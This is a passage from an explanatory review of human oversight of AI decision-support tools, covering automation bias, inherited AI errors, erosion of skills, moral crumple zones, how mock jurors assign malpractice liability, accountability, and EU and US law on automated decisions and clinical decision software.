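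The two studies reached different results on accuracy because they compared adjustable forecasts with different alternatives. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 25 percentiles on average, the model's by 17.5 and adjusted forecasts by 18.1. If the right to adjust raises the share of people who use the model from 32% to 76%, the average error falls from 22.6 to 19.8. If everyone would have used the model anyway, the average error rises from 17.5 to 18.1. The right to adjust therefore improves accuracy when it leads enough people to use a model they would otherwise reject.

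### What people prefer and what it costs them

People like to keep control even when they use it badly. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants who could adjust the forecasts were more confident in them than those who could not (48 versus 41 on a 100-point scale), although their forecasts were less accurate. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, participants answered 75 on average, where 100 meant always.

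Preferences were also a poor guide in the cognitive forcing experiment, where people handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked least. Professionals may also disagree with each other, as the pilots in the flight simulator did about recommendations.

People often take longer to use evidence without a verdict than to use a prediction, though the extra time varied widely across the experiments described earlier. Whether they are willing to spend that time probably depends on what is at stake. Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people are less likely to overrely on AI when they could make a serious mistake, such as sending an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

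Screen time can understate the work that a system creates. During a colonoscopy, detection software marks possible polyps (small growths) on the camera's video of the bowel. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, the software adds only nine seconds to the inspection, but doctors remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Unnecessary removals add laboratory costs and may worry patients.

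### How relying on AI looks to an employer

Workers may also ignore good advice because they worry about how following it will look. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. For each image, they chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist would rate their work, and about 30% of the freelancers would be offered a second job at double the pay.

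For some workers, the evaluator saw only the accuracy of their final answers. For others, the evaluator also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the evaluator was instructed to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same AI-assisted task again.

| | Evaluator saw accuracy only | Evaluator also saw reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
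| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible spent about 10% longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate. They were also no better at deciding when to switch. Both groups would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their good record on Upwork did not remove the effect.

The workers' fear appears to have been justified. When Almog asked rehired workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended only on accuracy. Suppose a worker thinks their own answer has a 30% chance of being right and the AI's has a 60% chance. Switching would add 0.3 correct answers on average, but the penalty for switching is equivalent to losing slightly more than a third of a correct answer. A worker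 who expects that penalty would therefore be rational to keep the worse answer.

This pressure is the opposite of the fear of blame discussed earlier, which can make a judge follow a risk tool's recommendation. Which of the two is stronger probably depends on what other people see. After one disastrous decision, they may ask why the judge ignored the recommendation. If they have a record of hundreds of decisions, they can see how often someone defers to the AI. An information-only system doesn't create a record of accepted answers, although a log of which documents people opened might cause similar worries.

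### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

People can also go on making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells. In the first phase, some had help from a simulated AI, which was right on 50 of 60 samples but wrong on all ten that were 40% dark and 60% light. In the second phase, everyone worked without AI.

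*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings would help. The table compares one experiment from each paper. In the later experiment, the AI was instead always wrong on samples that were 60% dark.

| Errors on the kind of sample the AI got wrong | First phase | Second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: AI in the first phase | 35% | 18% |
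| 2023: never had AI | 6% | 5% |
| 2026: AI in the first phase, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026: AI in the first phase, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| 2026: never had AI | 4% | 6% |

People may have made some of the errors in the second phase because they needed time to get used to working alone. This might also help explain why chess players make weaker moves after advice stops. But people who had used the AI were also more likely to label evenly mixed samples in the direction of its error, although it had never rated such samples. This suggests they had learned a wrong rule from it.

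Practising without the AI first did not protect people from its mistakes. In another of the 2023 experiments, participants who first classified 40 samples alone got 7% of the critical samples wrong, then 37% once they began using the biased AI. About 81% of all participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, so noticing them was often not enough to prevent errors either.

The evidence on warnings is mixed. In the first of the 2026 experiments, students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the critical samples while using it, while students given no accuracy figure made errors on 29%. Those who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct made errors on 20%, which was not significantly different from either group. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes significantly reduced errors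 across the two phases. In the third experiment, shown in the table, the same warning had little effect while people were using the AI, and afterwards the difference between 15% and 24% was not significant.

Participants in these experiments spent only minutes on a very simple task and were not told the right answers after the practice trials. Doctors who later learn the correct diagnosis would have a chance to unlearn mistakes they picked up from the AI. None of the experiments tested an information-only design, so they don't show whether misleading evidence would have the same lasting effect.

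### Learning from explanations without a recommendation

Accurate AI help can improve people's decisions without teaching them anything. Gajos and Mamykina asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Participants answered three questions on each nutrition fact, the first and third without help and the second with the AI's help.

The researchers tested three designs in separate experiments. In each experiment, they also measured learning on facts for which participants got no AI help and were told only whether their answers were right.

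| AI's help on the second question | Immediate gain | Learning | Learning without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs improved people's answers while they had the AI's help, but only explanations without a recommendation led to significantly more learning than no AI help. A typical explanation was that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants had to work out which meal this supported, whereas a recommendation let them skip that step. Making their own judgement first did not help people learn, perhaps because they then simply accepted or rejected the AI's answer.

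The result held in a second sample, but Gajos and Mamykina measured learning only within a session of several minutes, and their simulated AI was always right. People might learn a wrong fact from a wrong explanation just as well. The explanations were also short and easy to apply to a choice between two meals, unlike a screen full of evidence on seven possible diagnoses. People who enjoy demanding mental work learned more from explanations alone than others did (0.39 compared with 0.26).

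People picked up an AI's errors from its labels in the tissue experiments but learned nothing from correct recommendations about meals. The two tasks differed in what people could copy. Tissue samples of the same kind came up repeatedly, so people could reuse the label from one sample on the next. Knowing that the left-hand meal has more fat doesn't help with a different pair of meals unless the person also remembers why. Recommendations may therefore teach people habits for cases that look alike, including bad habits, without teaching the reasons behind them.

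### Measured and predicted loss of professional skill

Few studies have measured whether AI erodes doctors' skills, despite common warnings that it will. Sánchez's review found direct evidence in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced detection software. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the decline was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

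Measured performance declined, but the cause is uncertain. The study was not randomised, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have searched less carefully without losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. If so, they might quickly return to careful searching once they worked without the software, without the retraining that a lost ability might require.

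Detection software of this kind marks possible polyps for the doctor to judge. If it caused the decline, information-only designs can weaken skills too. The skill most at risk is probably the one the software takes over, in this case finding polyps. Similarly, a system that selects evidence might preserve people's ability to interpret it but weaken their ability to search for it. That ability is worth keeping, as the fact-checkers described earlier show. Once they had practised, they no longer gained from AI-selected evidence.

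Exposure to AI can also change how professionals decide without making their decisions worse. Vicente and Matute (2026) describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed their decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria. If those criteria were better than the clinicians' own, the change would be an improvement.

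To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to assign professionals at random to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups without it. Hospitals that already use such software can at least have doctors work without it on a random sample of cases and check whether their results change over time.

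## Who is responsible for an AI-assisted decision

Clinicians who unknowingly adopt a model's criteria may start to make decisions that reflect those criteria instead of their own priorities. It then becomes unclear whose decisions they are and who should answer for them. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) separates three senses of responsibility and illustrates the problem with Susan, a recruiter who has to choose one person from many applicants. Her tool ranks the applicants and recommends the most promising. She understands roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education.

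| Sense of responsibility | What it asks about Susan | How she could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Is it fair to blame or penalise her for the choice? | A fault she could not have discovered hid the best application |
| Attributability | Does the choice express what she values in an applicant? | The ranking rewards long experience, but she cares more about team spirit |
| Answerability | Can she explain and justify the choice? | She knows that the applicant came first, but not why |

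A person can be responsible for a decision in one sense but not in another. For example, a manager may take the blame for an employee's decision. If Susan hires the top-ranked applicant without opening the application, she cannot justify the choice, but her employer could still fairly blame her for carelessness.

### When a recommendation contains someone else's values

Philosophers writing about AI have mostly discussed accountability, for example who to blame when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. Zeiser argues that decision-support tools also create a problem of attributability, which can arise even when nothing goes wrong. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

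1. A decision is a person's own to the extent that it expresses that person's value judgements.
2. A recommendation rests on value judgements, such as what the decision should achieve and which costs are acceptable.
3. If a user follows a recommendation without understanding and endorsing those judgements, they influence the outcome without being the user's.
4. The decision is therefore less the user's own.

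Suppose one applicant scores 9 for experience and 5 for training, and another scores 6 and 9. A tool that gives experience 70% of the weight puts the first applicant ahead, by 7.8 to 6.9. Susan, who is hiring, would have given experience only 40%, which puts the second ahead, by 7.8 to 6.6. If she follows the tool and hires the first applicant, her decision expresses a preference for experience over training that she does not hold. This is not overreliance in the usual sense, because the tool has every fact right. According to Zeiser, it would not be enough for the tool's weights to match hers by coincidence, because she would not know that they matched.

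The second premise is hard to deny, since every recommendation relies on some set of payoffs. One system Zeiser describes learned from past decisions to predict which therapy clinicians would choose for a breast cancer patient, and doctors can read its probabilities as recommendations. The clinicians had already made judgements such as how much nausea a longer life is worth, so the system's designers did not have to.

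The third premise is easier to dispute. Susan hires for a company, so even without the tool she would apply some criteria she did not choose. If those don't make her decisions less her own, perhaps the tool's criteria don't either. However, she can read a written hiring policy and accept it or object to it, which she cannot do with weights she can't see. The argument is therefore stronger against value judgements that are hidden from her than against ones that other people made but she can examine.

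Zeiser suggests either showing users a tool's values, so that they can decide whether to endorse them, or letting users adjust them. Common types of explanation do only part of this. A heat map, for example, does not show whether the area it highlights should have mattered. Adjustable weights would solve Susan's problem more directly. In medicine, the patient's values should often decide the matter, so a tool that matched only the doctor's values could still lead to the wrong treatment.

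### Value judgements in what a system measures

Leaving out the recommendation might also avoid the problem. Zeiser calls systems that do this "descriptive". If a program classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, the doctor and patient can still decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone, depending on what they value.

Zeiser argues that descriptive systems can also weaken attributability, because their designers must decide what to measure, which data to use and what counts as fair. Zeiser cites a study by Buolamwini and Gebru in which commercial programs that classify people's gender from photographs made the most errors on women with darker skin, largely because the training data did not represent them well. Collecting better data requires deciding which groups it should represent, and there is no neutral way to decide that.

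Suppose Susan's tool makes no recommendation but shows each applicant's longest career gap in bold and puts volunteer work on the second page. She will probably give the gaps more weight than she otherwise would, which counts against people who took time off to raise children. Susan values gender balance and may not realise that the display could reduce it.

One objection is that everyone relies on information that other people have selected. A doctor who orders a blood test depends on a laboratory's definition of a normal result, and a judge depends on what witnesses thought worth mentioning. If relying on such choices made a decision less one's own, people could call hardly any decision their own. Zeiser accepts that people cannot avoid this dependence, but replies that machine learning involves value judgements at many steps, which designers often make by intuition instead of a formal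 method.

This reply is a better argument against poorly documented tools than against AI. A program whose makers published their choices might be no worse in this respect than a blood test. Zeiser also treats attributability as a matter of degree, which weakens the objection because a small loss of ownership need not be a problem. An information-only design usually leaves more of the decision with Susan than a ranking does, because she still has to compare the applicants by her own standards. How much more depends on whether she would object to the tool's choice of information if she knew about it.

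Zeiser does not specify which decisions need this kind of ownership. A patient with a suspected bleed probably cares more about whether the reading is correct than about whose values it reflects, but may feel differently about a decision to end treatment.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when a complex automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, and blaming these people similarly protects the technology's reputation. A moral crumple zone is the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which there is nobody to blame.

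In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver behind the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver may have been looking at a phone. Elish allows that people in this position can make mistakes, but objects that public accounts treat those mistakes as the whole cause.

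A system's design can also make a person's mistake more likely. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. At one point the aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot then lowered the nose, the warning started again. The autopilot had worked correctly by its certification standards, so the pilots appeared to be the only part of the system that had failed.

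Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people look for an explanation before anyone has investigated. Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often blame falls on the wrong person.

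*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the concept to current AI with the example of a medical chatbot that recommends drugs a patient should not take. The nurse who was supposed to check its advice gets the blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) identifies a particular risk when a required human approval is only a formality. For example, an employee who must approve 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. That may be too little time to check any of them properly, but the organisation can still say that a person made all 300 decisions.

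### Whether information-only designs put blame in the right place

In an information-only design, the AI system makes no recommendation that the person could approve without scrutiny. The person has to examine the case, and so has more real control if the information is adequate and there is time to use it. But if the decision turns out badly, the person cannot blame it partly on a recommendation.

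In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, another of Elish's cases, operators were blamed for a decision they had based on misleading information. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which no system had advised them to do. Newspapers attributed the accident to human error. A presidential commission criticised the design of the control room, but it too emphasised the operators' failures.

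An information-only design makes blame fairer only if the display contains what the person needs. Otherwise, it can expose them to more blame without giving them more power. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* suggests recording both the decision and what operators could see when they approved it. Investigators could then tell whether an operator ignored a warning or never received one.

People's sense of responsibility is a poor guide to how much control they had. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems could erode accountability by making users feel less responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested in *Don't blame me* how restricting people's options affects how responsible they feel. Their 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies and had up to seven seconds to choose an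 action in each. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI system disabled those it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available depending on the group.

At least one of the available actions was safe in each of the first nine emergencies, but every action in the last one led to a crash. Afterwards, participants who could select only one action felt significantly less responsible than the others, while felt responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six options. Only the group with one option made significantly better decisions than the others.

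Nobody could have prevented the final crash, yet people who had a choice felt more responsible. A choice between actions that all fail may be enough to make people accept blame. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which a designer could use to make human oversight look genuine. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. The study measured the feelings of inexperienced people in a simulation, and professionals who face real consequences might react differently.

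### Mock jurors and missed brain bleeds

After a medical error in the United States, a jury may have to decide whether a doctor was negligent. Few real cases involving AI have reached a public verdict, so researchers have asked laypeople to judge hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, published in 2025. In one of the experiment's two cases, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient sued.

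| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

In a study led by Michael Bernstein, participants judged a radiologist who missed the same bleed in every version of a case. They blamed the radiologist more when an AI had found the bleed, and less when they learned that the AI makes errors. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to think AI gets everything right.

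Error rates are relevant because a jury hears only about cases that ended badly. Suppose 144 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. It flags about 130 scans with a bleed and 86 without one, so roughly 40% of its flags are false. Radiologists have to dismiss those 86 flags, and none of those patients will sue over a missed bleed. A juror who knows only that the software flagged this patient's scan can easily conclude that the radiologist ignored an obvious warning.

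The timing of the radiologist's own reading also affected blame. In a second experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 participants read about a patient who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleed. The patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the experiment defined this for them as the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use.

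The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's output. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the output, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so (p = 0.0002 for the difference). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase in the preprint is about 41%, or 22 percentage points.

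The rate after two readings was close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. An initial reading may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI. Jurors might see that reading as evidence that the radiologist exercised independent judgement, but the study did not test their reasons. It also did not cover cases where the AI misses the bleed too.

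Double reading could lower a hospital's legal risk without reducing the number of bleeds it misses. The radiologist gave the same wrong answer and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions of the story, so the difference in perceived liability is not evidence of greater accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* quotes the researchers as saying that two readings may take longer and would "presumably" be more accurate. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein said that the best way to find out is to have radiologists read the same cases under different workflows. In the experiments on criminal guilt described earlier, judging first improved people's initial answers but did not measurably improve their final ones.

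The AI in this story flagged the scan as abnormal but made no recommendation. Replacing recommendations with flags would therefore not protect a radiologist from this kind of blame, because a lawyer can point to a flag as easily as to a recommendation. Grayson Baird, a co-author, told Penn State that such penalties discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients then undergo more follow-up tests, which bring worry and expense.

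### Judging doctors who follow or reject treatment advice

Jurors may also have to judge a choice of treatment, where more than one option can be reasonable. Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts tend to favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, so the researchers recruited German doctors as well as members of the public.

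Each participant read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after a doctor gave either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The dose either followed or contradicted an AI system's advice. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Dose the patient received | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German doctors |
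|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing rows with the same dose shows how much the AI's support mattered. Among US adults, it raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Among German doctors, it raised the rating of the nonstandard dose by 0.76 points, but the smaller increase for the standard dose could be due to chance. Among the German public, the AI's support had a significant effect only for the standard dose.

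A doctor who gives an unusual dose seems legally safer with the AI's support than without it, at least before a US jury or a German medical expert. Tacconelli and colleagues found that when the AI advised a nonstandard dose, people considered it about equally reasonable to accept or reject the advice. Doctors were rated least reasonable when they rejected advice to give standard care, though even then their average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale. The study covered only one invented case.

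A tool that only provides information would not recommend a dose, so it would give the doctor neither this protection nor this exposure. Whether that benefits the doctor depends on how often the doctor would have disagreed with the advice.

### How accountability changes the use of automated advice

People may check automated advice more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured the kinds of error that such checking would have to prevent. Eighty students worked through simulated flights with 100 events that required a response, and half of the students had a computerised monitoring aid. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right.

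The aid failed to announce six events, and students who used it missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 among students without it. On six other events, the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges, and students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average. The aid still raised their correct responses overall from about 84 to 89.

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

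Results with professional pilots were less clear. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Professionals may also feel accountable already, in which case an experimenter's instructions would add little.

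Later experiments suggest that accountability and incentives can help, though most are small or test something slightly different. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. They made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but not if they were accountable for their performance. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) found that performance pressure improved how online workers used AI advice to detect fake reviews. In another experiment, 450 people used AI advice without having to justify their answers to anyone. A small cash bonus and immediate feedback raised the share of faulty advice they rejected from 20% to 42% (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*).

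Accountability can also make decisions worse if people try to please whoever will judge them. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, notes that anticipating a third party's preferences can lead to poorer choices. This is consistent with the behavior of the freelancers who ignored good AI advice when an evaluator could see how often they used it, and of judges who follow a risk tool to avoid criticism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other factors. A trial registered as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) is testing how responsibility for an AI's errors affects people's use of its forecasts, but it will not end until December 2027.

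Which decisions people have to justify matters as much as whether they have to justify any. A hospital could ask doctors for written reasons in a random sample of all cases, instead of for every override of the software. Following the software would then no longer be the easier option, and the hospital could see whether doctors who agreed with it had looked at the scan.

### The person affected by the decision

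Even if Susan decides carefully and independently, a rejected applicant may be unable to find out what happened or correct a mistake. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight focuses too much on the professional who uses the AI, and should also consider whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. By this standard, an override button is of little use to an applicant who doesn't know that a tool ranked them, or that it missed one of their qualifications.

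Some researchers have proposed telling people what would have led to a different result. The applicant might learn, for example, that two more years of management experience would have put them on the shortlist. Ji considers this a major advance but points out that it leaves the goal unquestioned. The applicant can get the experience but has no say in whether the job should require it.

An explanation is also of limited use if nobody can act on a complaint. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls this a "transparency fallacy", because the organisation appears accountable even though nobody can effectively check or challenge its decision. For example, an applicant who learns that career gaps lowered their ranking needs someone with the authority to reconsider the application.

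Neither design guarantees this. A ranking at least gives the applicant something specific to challenge, especially if an expert can examine how the tool produced it. But if Susan simply followed the ranking, she may have no reasons of her own to discuss. With an information-only tool, she should have reasons, but the applicant can challenge them only if she wrote them down.

Ji argues about what people are owed but gives no evidence on how well any method of contesting decisions works. The argument applies more easily to hiring or credit than to a suspected brain bleed, where a patient may be unconscious and able to question the decision only afterwards. Contesting a decision also takes time, confidence and knowledge of how institutions work. Ji notes that disadvantaged people often have fewer trusted guides and suffer more from a mistake, so they may need help to use any right to object.

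## How the law separates supporting a decision from making it

In the European Union, a rejected applicant's right to have a person reconsider the case can depend on whether a machine or a person made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

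Read literally, the word "solely" would exclude every predict-and-override design from Article 22, because a person makes the final decision in all of them. A company could then avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

### When a credit score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score (85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023) and outlined its method. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

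The CJEU considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The court found that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA produced this score automatically. On the third condition, the German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

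The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it would not have made a decision. The lender would have to explain the score but generally does not know how it was calculated, so OQ could be left without an explanation from either company.

According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan. The court's reasoning depended on how closely banks follow the score, so the score can fall under Article 22 even when an employee makes the final decision.

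A high refusal rate is weaker evidence of reliance than it seems, though. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of the 1,000 applicants who score below its cut-off. If loan officers who had never seen the scores would have refused 950 of those 970, the scores changed the outcome for 20 people. If the officers would have refused only 500 of them, the scores changed the outcome for 470, even though the bank refuses 97% of low scorers in both cases.

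The ruling also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how other companies use its scores. Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision at a bank that uses nothing else and only information at a bank that considers many factors. Yet a credit agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know which bank, employer or insurer will use the score, or how.

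Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and cites a US law that requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors behind them, however buyers use them. But the US law only requires disclosure, and Article 22 also forbids the decision unless an exception applies. An agency without a contract with the consumer would need the consumer's consent or a national law authorizing the score, even if buyers barely consult it. The German court doubted that Germany's existing law was enough, because it regulates how scores are used but not how they are produced.

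The court's reasoning might extend to tools that give no score or recommendation. If software printed some applicants' career gaps in bold and an employer rejected almost all of those applicants, the bold type would have much the same effect as a low credit score. But the CJEU ruled on a probability, and a court might not accept that displaying facts in a certain way counts as a decision.

### Later rulings and the proposed change to Article 22

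The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the CJEU built on this reasoning in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court had to decide how much she could learn about the check. It ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied but need not disclose the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority can examine the material in private and decide what the customer may see. The CJEU also suggested that it might be enough to tell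 her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

National courts have had to decide when human review is more than a formality. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers lost their accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The burden of proof mattered because the drivers could not have known what the reviewers saw.

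In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. At present, a company's claim that automation was necessary for a contract may be weaker if a human could make the decision equally well. Under the proposal, that possibility alone would no longer defeat the claim. According to a trade union study that Turki reports, Uber could then have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. Drivers could still ask for human intervention under the contract exception, but the software could suspend them first.

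It is unclear whether the proposal will become law. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early draft by EU governments because it appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft published in May, still discussed how to judge necessity when a human could also decide. The governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November 2026, and the existing Article 22 remains in force.

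### Informing a clinician or directing one

US law draws a similar line for medical software, but for a different purpose. Software that counts as a medical device falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which may require evidence of safety and effectiveness before a company can sell it. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. The agency explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria:

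1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

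Software that analyses a head CT fails the first criterion regardless of what it displays. A program that only selects four cross-sections is a device, just like one that reports a bleed. The distinction between informing and directing therefore matters mainly for software that works with written records and individual test results.

For such software, FDA accepts outputs that "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision but not ones that replace or direct the professional's judgement. A list of treatments qualifies, even if ranked by priority, but a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction does not. Software that searches a patient's records for signs of stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm does not qualify either. A ranked list may steer a doctor towards one treatment more strongly than an alarm does, yet only the list can avoid regulation. FDA's distinction differs from the one between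 predict-and-override and information-only designs because it depends partly on how specific and urgent the output is.

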